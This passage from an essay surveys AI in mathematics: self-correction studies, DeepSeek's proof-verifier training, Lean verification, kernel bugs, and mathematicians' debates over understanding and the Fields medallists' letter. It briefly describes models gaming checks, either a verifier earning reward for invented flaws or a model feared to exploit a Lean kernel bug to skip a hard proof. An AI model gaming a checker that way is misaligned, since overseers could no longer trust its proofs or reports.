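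The infinite product q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴… begins q − 24q² + 252q³ when multiplied out. Ramanujan conjectured in 1916 that for every prime p, the coefficient of qᵖ is at most 2p^(11/2) in absolute value. For p = 3 the limit is about 842, well above 252. A computer can check individual primes this way, but it can't check them all because there are infinitely many.

Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in 1974, using theory that mathematicians had developed over decades about the geometry of equations. Sarnak acknowledges that a machine with access to that theory could answer at once, so the test excludes it.

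Sarnak predicts that the machine will fail here and on most theorems whose known proofs depend on such theories. He expects theorem provers to be useful the way the chess program Stockfish is useful to competitive players, by extending what people have already worked out. Gamburd puts OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in this category, since the model started from everything mathematicians had published.

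If a machine passed the test, it would show that at least that machine can do more than combine human methods, because it would have had to find on its own either a substitute for decades of theory or a short proof that everyone had missed. Sarnak worries that mathematicians might then know that important statements are true without understanding why.

A failure would show much less. Ramanujan could not prove his conjecture either, and a mathematician today who had never learned the later theory would almost certainly fail too. Failure would be evidence that the machine depends on human theory, but mathematicians also depend on earlier mathematicians' theory.

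Today's language models cannot take the test as Sarnak describes it. They have learned from papers that contain Deligne's proof and the theory behind it, and cutting off their internet access does not remove what they learned. To approximate the test, developers would have to train a model only on texts from before 1916 or build a prover that starts with only the rules of logic.

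## The argument that models cannot check their own work

LeCun's formula does not apply if a model catches most of its own mistakes, but several experiments in 2023 suggested that models could not do this. Critics concluded that a language model needs an external check to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Self-review in 2023

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for mistakes, and then answer again. The models got no hint about whether the first answer was right. On the primary-school problems of GSM8K, every model they tried did worse after reviewing its work:

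| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| Llama-2 | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting gains from self-review had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. GPT-4's score rose to 97.5% with this help, but the method requires already having the answers, which makes the model unnecessary. In a test of debate, three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's answers, using nine responses in total, scored 83.0%, while a simple vote among nine separate responses scored 88.2%.

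GPT-4's score fell partly because the test was easy for it. It first answered 191 of the 200 questions correctly, so a review could fix at most nine answers but could spoil 191. For the score to rise, the share of wrong answers it fixed had to be more than 21 times the share of right answers it spoiled. But Llama-2 had far more wrong answers to fix, and its score fell the most.

In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour, a task where checking ought to be easy. They used 100 networks, each with 10 to 17 points and about 24 connections. GPT-4 coloured 16 of them correctly at the first attempt. When it was allowed to check its own colourings and try again up to 15 times, only one of its 100 final answers was correct.

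GPT-4 had produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the networks. In 39 of them it rejected the colouring because of a clash that did not exist, and in the other it ran out of attempts first. In a separate test, GPT-4 judged 500 colourings, of which 118 were correct. It approved 30, and only five of those were correct. Thirty colourings picked at random would have included about seven correct ones.

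When an ordinary program did the checking, GPT-4's score rose to nearly 40%. It made little difference whether the program listed every mistake or just told GPT-4 to try again. GPT-4 also reached 40% when it made 15 separate guesses and the program picked out any correct one. The improvement therefore came from more attempts and a reliable check, and hardly at all from GPT-4 learning from criticism.

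### The premise and Kambhampati's advice

An ordinary program can check a colouring much more easily than it can find one. A network of 14 points has 3¹⁴, or nearly 4.8 million, possible colourings in three colours, but checking one takes a single comparison per connection. Stechly and colleagues doubted that this difference helps a language model. They argued that if a model answers by retrieving something similar to its training text, the amount of computation a task would take does not matter. The general case against self-checking rests on the premise that judging a solution is no easier for a model than finding one.

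In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, one of the three researchers, praised models as a source of ideas but described their answers as guesses that an external verifier still has to check. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) describes a method in which the model proposes a solution and a sound verifier, one that never accepts a wrong solution, tests it. If the solution fails, the next prompt includes the problems the verifier found.

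Kambhampati's group later tested the reasoning model o1 on planning puzzles and network colouring in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024). It made better guesses than earlier models and seemed to gain more from a verifier's feedback. It still could not reliably tell when a puzzle had no solution, and in most such cases it offered an incoherent plan.

### Training a model to check proofs

Nobody had trained the models of 2023 specifically to find mistakes in proofs. DeepSeek did so two years later, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They had noticed that models rewarded for final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws, the opposite of GPT-4's mistake with the colourings. A model that had to write and assess a proof in one go also tended to call it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found errors. Their training had five parts:

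1. The team collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs and had a model attempt them. Mathematicians marked a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.
2. The team trained a verifier by reinforcement learning to list a proof's flaws and give it a mark. The reward was 1 minus the difference between the verifier's mark and the mathematician's.
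3. A verifier could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right mark for an invented reason. Mathematicians therefore marked the verifier's reports too, and the team trained another model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the flaws in a report were real. Its mark then became part of the verifier's reward. By the meta-verifier's own marks, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.
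4. The team trained a proof writer, with the verifier's marks as its reward. The writer also had to assess its own proof, and earned more if the assessment was accurate.
5. As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new examples. The team had it examine each new proof many times and used repeated meta-verification to discard false objections. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking entirely.

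The proof itself counted for 76% of the writer's reward and the self-assessment for 24%. If the writer describes any flaws accurately, the rewards work out as follows:

| The proof | The writer's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 1.00 |
| correct | fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| fatally flawed | fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| fatally flawed | correct | 0 |

A model that can't find a correct proof therefore does better to admit it. Training that rewards only final answers doesn't encourage this, because a wrong answer scores zero whether or not the model expresses doubt.

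For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the most promising proofs in response to the objections, for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 checks. According to the mathematicians who marked the results, it solved five of the six problems of the 2025 IMO. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American university students, where the best human score that year was 90.

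If each check has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, all 64 will miss it only about once in 850 cases. But if the model never recognises that kind of flaw, 64 checks are no better than one. Models probably have fewer such blind spots on competition problems with thousands of similar examples in the training data than on research problems.

Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which took on First Proof's first batch, also writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language.

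The experiments by Huang, Stechly and their colleagues are still good evidence about how the models of 2023 performed when simply asked to review their own work. They no longer support the conclusion that language models cannot act as verifiers. DeepSeek's model judged proofs well enough to improve its own, which it probably could not have done if it found judging proofs as hard as writing them.

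### How many errors model verifiers miss

A verifier that helps a model win competitions may still miss many errors in research. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) measured this on the refereed solutions from First Proof's second batch. The team kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed, 13 flawed and three correct, and extracted 24 separate errors from their reports. They also used 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems and 100 research papers whose authors later announced a correction.

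| Proofs | Verifier | Known errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Competition solutions | GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs | about 90% |
| Research papers with later corrections | GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs | about 60% |
| First Proof solutions | GPT-5.5, one run, whole proof at once | 54% |
| First Proof solutions | GPT-5.5, one run, block by block | 66% |

GPT-5.5 found about 13 of the 24 errors in the First Proof solutions when it read each proof as a whole. About a quarter of its objections did not match any error the referees had found. Running the same check several times hardly helped, which suggests that it kept missing the same errors.

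The model did better when Barkallah and colleagues first had it rewrite the proof as separate blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument, and then check each block alone. In one olympiad solution, an earlier step had shown that a set cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later step used this as if all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That does not follow, because the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The model found the error when the two statements were side by side in a short block. On the First Proof solutions, repeated runs of this method raised the share of errors found from 66% to 71%.

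These percentages are shares of individual errors. A verifier may catch a larger share of flawed proofs, because it has to find only one serious error to reject a proof. The sample was also very small, at sixteen proofs, and GPT-5.5 itself decided whether an objection matched a referee's. Newer models may do better, but someone who relied on GPT-5.5 to referee a research paper in 2026 should have expected both missed errors and false alarms.

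### What Lean checks

A proof assistant such as Lean avoids this problem by following fixed rules. Here is a complete Lean theorem, adapted from overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The first line names the theorem `two_eq_two` and states, after the colon, that 2 = 2. The second line is the proof. The command `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. If the statement were 2 = 3, Lean would reject the proof. Someone who has no proof yet can write `sorry` instead, and Lean will let them continue but warn that the theorem is unproved.

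Lean turns such commands into a fully detailed proof and passes it to the kernel, which checks each step against the rules of Lean's logic. Lecture notes from MIT describe the kernel as the only part a user has to trust, and everything else, including any code a language model writes, as "untrusted search". The model's unreliability therefore does not matter, provided that the kernel works and the statement is the right one.

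Kambhampati's advice has become standard practice in AI mathematics, with Lean as the outside checker. The programming-languages group of the computing society ACM called Lean the "de facto choice" for AI systems that do mathematics, according to a presentation by Lean (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have released Lean proofs with many of their main results. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how anyone who subscribes to a leading AI model can use Lean to verify their own papers.

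Autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into a language like Lean, made this practical. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard began a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that the nth powers of two positive integers never add up to the nth power of another integer when n is at least 3. The work was expected to take a community of mathematicians years. In 2026, Claude produced a complete Lean proof in 11 days, working largely on its own, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

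Lean can miss errors made in translating a written proof into its formal language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with its Lean version and concluded that the two do not correspond. They also proved that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no program can do in every case.

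The objection concerns the written proof more than the theorem. If a Lean statement correctly expresses the theorem and its proof is valid, the theorem is true, even if the paper argues for it badly. But the Lean proof does not show that the paper's argument works. A person can still check a particular translation despite the general result.

### Four questions about the Riemann proof

Buzzard explained what else can go wrong in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published on 12 November. Before trusting a Lean proof, he wrote, one should ask:

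1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Eight days later, Alpöge released the Riemann proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four questions.

Buzzard illustrates the danger of a wrong statement with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n ≥ 3. This looks right but is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement, but they could miss a mistake that made the theorem too easy to prove.

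Roughly 290 papers in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, and Buzzard estimated that in about 38 of them the code did not even state the main theorem. In one, on an algebra problem from 1960, the code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the main theorem, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

Some statements are also long. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formalized, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check because Mathlib already contained it, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.

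Compiling the code, which means having Lean process every file without errors, mostly takes computing power. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof, including Rubinstein, who used the University of Waterloo's servers.

Code that compiles may not prove what it seems to. It could, for example, redefine a term or add the desired conclusion as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. The on-screen result can also mislead. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a tiny bogus proof that one version of Lean marked as checked because of a bug. For the Riemann proof, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's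 theorem was identical to it. Rubinstein found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

*The Footprint Moved*, published on the website Artificial Wasteland, applies Buzzard's questions to 26 AI-written Lean files from the same site. Six kernels each accepted the final versions of all 26 files. Two files had needed repairs to compile in the newest version of Lean, and 13 descriptions on the site had overstated what the files proved. In this small sample, the descriptions were much less reliable than the proofs.

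### Kernel bugs and a verified checker

Buzzard's last question had become urgent in the summer. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

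Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. Another user reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement would follow, and Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of that user's report. But the disproof had also passed nanoda, an independently written checker, because Kumar used a week-old version with an unrelated bug that let it through.

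The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson saw this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on his blog Machine Logic, he wrote that he knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used AI to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These findings came from deliberate tests rather than from mistaken proofs that somebody had believed, but they show that a second checker can help if it is up to date.

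Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, wanted a checker proven never to accept a false theorem. He recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI had become very good at finding kernel bugs, and that some people feared a model might exploit one to avoid writing a difficult proof, though he had not seen any model do so unasked. His first attempt, built with Claude, rechecked every step of a proof by justifying it in set theory, and was too slow for practical use.

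His next checker, con-leche, came with a general proof instead. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. As de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

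Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof about con-leche, and Lean's compiler, which turns con-leche into a running program, could still have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to share a bug, so a false proof would be very unlikely to pass both checkers.

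Con-leche and con-ron both accepted the Riemann proof, as did Lean's official kernel and several checkers written by other people in different programming languages. They checked an exported copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Rubinstein separately ran nanoda on the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the result depends, and it found no errors. When Sernau's shorter version appeared, Rubinstein spent five hours running it through six kernels, all of which accepted it.

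## The argument that models do not understand or create mathematics

A critic can accept that a model's proof passes every check and still say that the model does not understand mathematics. Critics also commonly object that solving problems set by others is only a small part of creating mathematics. Some forms of these objections are predictions that later models could refute, but others do not depend on what a model can prove.

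### What the critics claimed

In March 2023 the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull published an essay in the New York Times, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*. Their main example was a falling apple. "The apple falls" is a description, and "the apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds the reason, gravity, and so also covers objects that nobody has dropped. Chomsky and his co-authors argued that programs like ChatGPT can describe and predict but cannot tell what is possible from what is impossible, an ability they considered the mark of true intelligence.

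Ernest Davis made the narrower claim the same year, in *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence*, that no existing program could reliably solve word problems that combine simple mathematics with everyday knowledge. For example, if one shirt takes an hour to dry on a line, five shirts also take an hour, but a pupil who only looks at the numbers may answer five hours. Davis thought this weakness would matter in applied mathematics but left open whether it would matter for research in pure mathematics.

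The applied mathematician Tamara Kolda, who contributed a problem to First Proof, considered future models in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*. She argued that even if developers eliminated false citations and other errors, a model would have no desire to solve a problem and no opinion on whether the question makes sense. Her human collaborators' opinions sometimes change her whole view of a subject.

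Other mathematicians are concerned with what mathematics is for. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), Michael Harris of Columbia University, who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, describes the primary goal of mathematics as expanding human understanding. In 2022, the Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh imagined a machine called Alephzero that taught itself the graduate textbooks overnight. Gamburd recounts that Venkatesh cared about the machine's effect on people and set aside whether it could reach mathematics beyond human comprehension. Venkatesh thought such machines might lead mathematicians to rewrite their language and concepts so thoroughly that mathematicians of today and of the near future could hardly understand each other.

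### Which claims the results can test

Davis's claim is about what programs do, so anyone can test it again. He did so in 2024 and found o1 much better than GPT-4 at science and mathematics problems. His caution about pure mathematics was also justified, because models later proved famous theorems and he had never said they couldn't. Those proofs are little help in judging whether current models still make everyday mistakes in applied problems.

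Chomsky and his co-authors were writing mainly about language and science, but mathematics offers a sharp test of their claim that a program cannot say what could not be the case. The proofs that VP ≠ VNP rule out every possible shortcut of a certain kind for computing the permanent, including those nobody has thought of. As a prediction about what language models can produce, the claim has therefore failed in mathematics. It fairly described many answers in 2023, and GPT-5 still sometimes "proved" false theorems two years later.

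A critic can also accept all these proofs and deny that producing them took any understanding. Kolda, for instance, has "no illusions about AI consciousness or genuine reasoning capability". Test scores cannot refute a claim that is compatible with all of them, so the argument then has to be about what understanding is.

In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Williamson (2026) argues that predicting text well enough requires some sort of understanding. He hides one symbol in a proof from a well-known textbook on algebraic geometry. Any mathematician can see that the symbol must stand for a point, but identifying which point requires knowing some geometry and following the argument from the previous page. A program that reliably fills such gaps must have some way of working out what the proof requires. Critics can reply that "some sort of understanding" may still be very unlike a person's.

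Researchers can sometimes look inside a network to see how it gets its answers. Williamson cites a small network trained to add whole numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37. The network learned a method based on the Fourier transform. It represented each number as a position on several circles and added numbers by combining rotations, much as one adds hours on a clock. So at least one network contains a mathematical method that nobody programmed into it. Large language models are far harder to analyze this way.

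Harris's claim about the goal of mathematics is a value judgement, so an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be evidence against it. Evidence can show, however, whether people understand more or less mathematics because of AI.

### New proofs and new constructions

"Creating mathematics" covers several activities, and models have done much better at some than at others. The evidence is strongest for proofs, which make up most of OpenAI's October release.

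Models have also produced new constructions, such as the polynomial map that disproved the Jacobian conjecture and the exotic four-dimensional spheres. Gowers (2026) points out in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that the line between a construction and a proof can be hard to draw. Ivan Vinogradov proved in 1937 that every odd number above some limit is the sum of three primes. One could describe this as finding a suitable limit, but nearly all the work is in proving the result for the odd numbers above it. The exotic spheres likewise needed both a construction and a proof.

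In the same post, from August, Gowers doubted that models were better than people at every aspect of mathematics. He reasoned that if they were, there would already have been a flood of results, because models work so much faster than people. OpenAI's October release, less than two months later, was such a flood. It removes this reason for doubt, but it does not show that models had overtaken people at everything, because people had chosen the problems.

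### New conjectures

Computers produced conjectures long before language models existed. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti that proposed statements about networks, and mathematicians published papers about some of them. Programs can easily generate statements that fit the known cases, but those statements may still be false. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it equals 1,681, which is 41². Most statements that pass such checks are uninteresting even if true, so the hard part is choosing the ones worth a mathematician's time.

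There is less evidence that language models can make this choice. In AlphaEvolve's work on orderings of cards, for example, the mathematicians, not AlphaEvolve, noticed the pattern. Models also did poorly on SOOHAK's flawed questions, which test the more basic skill of noticing that a question makes no sense. But they caught some of the flaws, which counts against Kolda's view that a model has no opinion on the matter.

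A blogger's account of daily work shows that much remains to be done even when a model can prove things. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates a productivity gain of about 50%, although AI often does in minutes what used to take hours. The job also includes thinking of theorems, writing them down and reorganizing the result, and AI is still bad at some of these steps. A 50% gain would result if AI did a third of the old work instantly and left the rest unchanged.

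### New definitions and theories

The evidence that models create mathematics is weakest for definitions and theories. The famous results of 2026 answered questions that people had asked, using concepts that people had defined, such as the lasagna modules in the second proof about exotic spheres.

Models write definitions in a narrow sense, since any long Lean proof needs them for its intermediate steps. A definition becomes part of a theory when other mathematicians find that it makes their work easier, which can take decades. Évariste Galois was using groups of permutations by 1832. His main paper on them appeared in 1846, Arthur Cayley gave an abstract definition of a group in 1854, and the idea became standard only later in the century. Models have been proving major theorems since May 2026, so it is too early to conclude much from the fact that no model has written a widely used definition.

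Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, has pictured an AI oracle that settles any statement mathematicians give it but makes no definitions. He expects this limit to be temporary. *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) reports that he has repeatedly said AI will become robustly superhuman at mathematics, and that he has stopped taking graduate students because he cannot guarantee them a research career. The prospect affects him personally because what he loves most is solving hard problems and being the first to do so (*Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else*, Quanta Magazine, 2026).

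An oracle of this kind would still leave mathematicians plenty to do. It could confirm that if 1 counted as a prime, numbers would no longer factor into primes in only one way. But a mathematician would have to think of asking, and then decide that unique factorization matters more than a slightly simpler definition of a prime.

The philosopher Yehuda Rav argued in 1999 that mathematicians need proofs for more than their conclusions. In his thought experiment, which Enayat (2026) retells in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, a machine called PYTHIAGORA can decide any well-formed problem a mathematician types in. The machine's user would never see the methods, constructions and links to other problems that proofs also contain. Vinogradov's theorem, for example, came out of work related to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.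 A machine that had simply answered "true" to Goldbach's conjecture would have given nobody a reason to develop Vinogradov's methods.

Unlike Rav's machine, which only gives a verdict on whether a statement is true, today's models also provide a proof. The proof contains the methods used, so how much readers can learn from it depends largely on how readable it is.

### Thurston's answer and Tao's three stages

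The Fields medallist William Thurston wrote the best-known account of what mathematicians are trying to produce, in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. Collas (2026) notes in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding, rather than how they prove theorems. For Thurston, theorems and proofs were a means to that end. He illustrated this understanding with the derivative, which one can think of as the slope of a curve, as a speed, or as the best straight-line approximation near a point, among other ways. A student who knows only the rule that turns x² into 2x can get full marks in a test and still lack most of this understanding.

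Thurston also described how correct proofs can damage a subject. As a young man he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a few years mathematicians were leaving the field and telling students to avoid it, because they thought he was "cleaning it out". He believed many good questions remained. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into helping others learn his way of thinking, and proved fewer theorems himself than he might have.

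Terence Tao divides work on a proof into three stages: generating it, verifying it, and digesting it. In a post that Weinreich quotes, he argues that some of the prestige of being first to generate a proof will have to pass to the people who verify and digest it. In his congress lecture, Tao split digestion into three steps: a clear written account, acceptance by other mathematicians, and inclusion in the standard theory that students learn.

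AI has sped up generation and verification far more than the later steps. Suppose specialists in a field can digest 50 new proofs a year and models start generating 500 a year. After two years, 900 proofs will be waiting to be digested, a problem Tao calls "proof indigestion".

Models could also help mathematicians digest proofs, but Tao thinks their writing has been mixed so far. Their grammar and layout are nearly faultless, but they often dwell on trivial steps and rush through the new idea, as First Proof's referees also found. He warns that too much polish can do harm, because an apology or an unusually careful lemma in a human's proof shows where the author had trouble and where the reader should slow down. As a young man, Tao learned how Jean Bourgain thought by struggling angrily through his difficult papers.

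### An unread proof and a three-page proof

The Riemann proof had passed the first two stages within a day of its release, but hardly anyone could begin to read it. Alpöge published only Lean code, and he was joking when he said that a written version had run to more than 250,000 pages. The real length is about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Reading it at 20 pages a day would take more than eight years.

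Two days after the release, Rubinstein posted 265 pages of an unfinished guide for human readers, written with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 numbered statements in the language of classical number theory, but it does not fully prove any of them. The rest of the argument is in the Lean files, and the guide lists what remains to be written up. Luke Sernau's shorter Lean version also has an edition meant to be more readable. It is about 300,000 lines long, roughly four times the length of the compact one.

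The overall plan is easier to follow. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas, divides the argument into 14 components and summarizes it in three steps:

1. A long argument from several branches of number theory gives an upper limit for certain sums over primes.
2. If the zeta function had a zero with a real part above ½, these sums would have to exceed the limit somewhere, so there is no such zero.
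3. The relevant zeros come in pairs on opposite sides of ½. A zero with real part 0.3 would have a partner at 0.7, which the previous step has excluded. All of them must therefore have a real part of exactly ½.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof, so many people want to understand it.

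In early October, OpenAI released a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, and it quickly became easier to read. Within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians were posting ever simpler versions, most worked out with the help of models. Several people used Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to simplify Ben Green's reformulation further. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, got it down to three pages. He said the proof became shorter because he had been trying to use more elementary tools.

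Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who wrote another version, generally asks a model to explain the main new ideas in an AI paper rather than reading it directly. He then tries to fill in the details himself and goes back with questions when he gets stuck. He compares this to asking a human author to explain a paper. A model that an expert can learn from in this way can explain mathematics in at least a practical sense, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that language models cannot explain.

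Weinreich doubts that people who work through a model are digesting anything. He compares them to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure of a win and a loss, or two draws, without having played any chess. His example is Tao's own "digestion" of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, in which Tao, as he disclosed, reported thoughts that an AI had generated.

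The comparison fits someone who only passes text along, but it fits Kerr less well because he reconstructs the argument himself. A good test would be whether a person can explain the proof to a colleague without the model. Tristan Buckmaster passed such a test with the result on fluid flow that he and Alpöge had obtained with AI assistance. According to Gamburd, he explained its main ideas to Tao by telephone in half an hour.

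The two cases do not yet show that some AI proofs will stay unreadable. Mathematicians had about a month to simplify the Landau–Siegel proof. The Riemann proof was only two weeks old by early December, and it drew on far more mathematics.

### The Fields medallists' statement

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that language models can solve major problems in many fields, but objected to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark.

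The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then study the solution, simplify it and teach it, until a student could learn it from a textbook. If a company produces the solution and moves on, nobody may do that later work. The medallists fear that the mass production of "true/false" statements "could destroy fertile ground", much as Thurston's theorems led mathematicians to leave the study of foliations. They also complain of rushed announcements that fail to credit earlier work. They still think AI could speed up genuine study and understanding.

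More than 7,200 people had signed the Fields medallists' letter by 16 September. Gowers agreed with much of it but did not sign. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) objects to treating understanding as the only proper goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that, while others have the opposite priority. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both.

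Gowers does share the medallists' view that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began with the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125. The differences between neighbours are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are both 6. He found that repeating this with nth powers always leads to the constant n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. He did not prove the theorem, but the discovery helped him years later when he studied polynomials. A pupil who had asked a model for the answer might have missed this pattern.

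Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains two more critical replies. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that the standard of understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages that no one person fully absorbs, and mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not digested. He is right that the problem is older than AI, but specialists understood each part of the classification as they wrote it, whereas people trying to understand the Riemann proof have to start from the finished code.

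M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists that mathematics is about understanding, but says that universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing papers. He finds it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for doing well in it. His argument implies that mathematicians would have to change how they hire and promote people to put the medallists' view into practice.

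Weinreich goes further than the medallists and wants to keep AI out of mathematics altogether. He thinks that writing a proof is essential to understanding it, and that a mathematician who leaves the writing to a model loses something that reading cannot replace. If AI papers become common, he would let anyone who can show full command of a result claim a share in it, even after publication. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges mathematicians to stop asking what will happen to their subject and decide what they want to happen. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, also puts understanding first, but thinks mathematicians could take communal pride in an insightful proof by a model.

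### Whether models will explain and build theories too

Doğan also asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and at nothing else. Williamson's experience is a reason to take the question seriously. Only two years before his lecture, he predicted that language models would not give mathematicians useful answers. When he began preparing the lecture in May 2026, he still expected to need several slides to persuade mathematicians that the models could sometimes help.

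Gamburd predicts that models will produce proofs so long and tangled that nobody could follow them in a lifetime, because developers can reward a model whenever Lean accepts its proof, and Lean accepts an unreadable proof as readily as a clear one. But this argument depends on how developers train models now, and they could choose other rewards. DeepSeek has already used mathematicians' marks to train a model that criticises proofs, and First Proof's referees now mark exposition separately. Developers could train models on such marks, though they would cost more than Lean's checks and be more open to dispute.

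Tao expects models to become much better at exposition. He is more doubtful about the last step, finding a result's natural general form and making it part of the standard theory, because that depends on slow agreement among many people. A model might still propose the definition they eventually agree on. The clearest sign of this would be mathematicians using a model's definition because it simplified their own work, including on problems the model had never seen.

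## Forecasts about AI and mathematics, and how they turned out

Tao doubts that models will build theories, but he gives no date, so it is hard to say when events would prove him wrong. Since 2021, however, several people have published forecasts about AI and mathematics that include a date and often a probability.

### The MATH dataset

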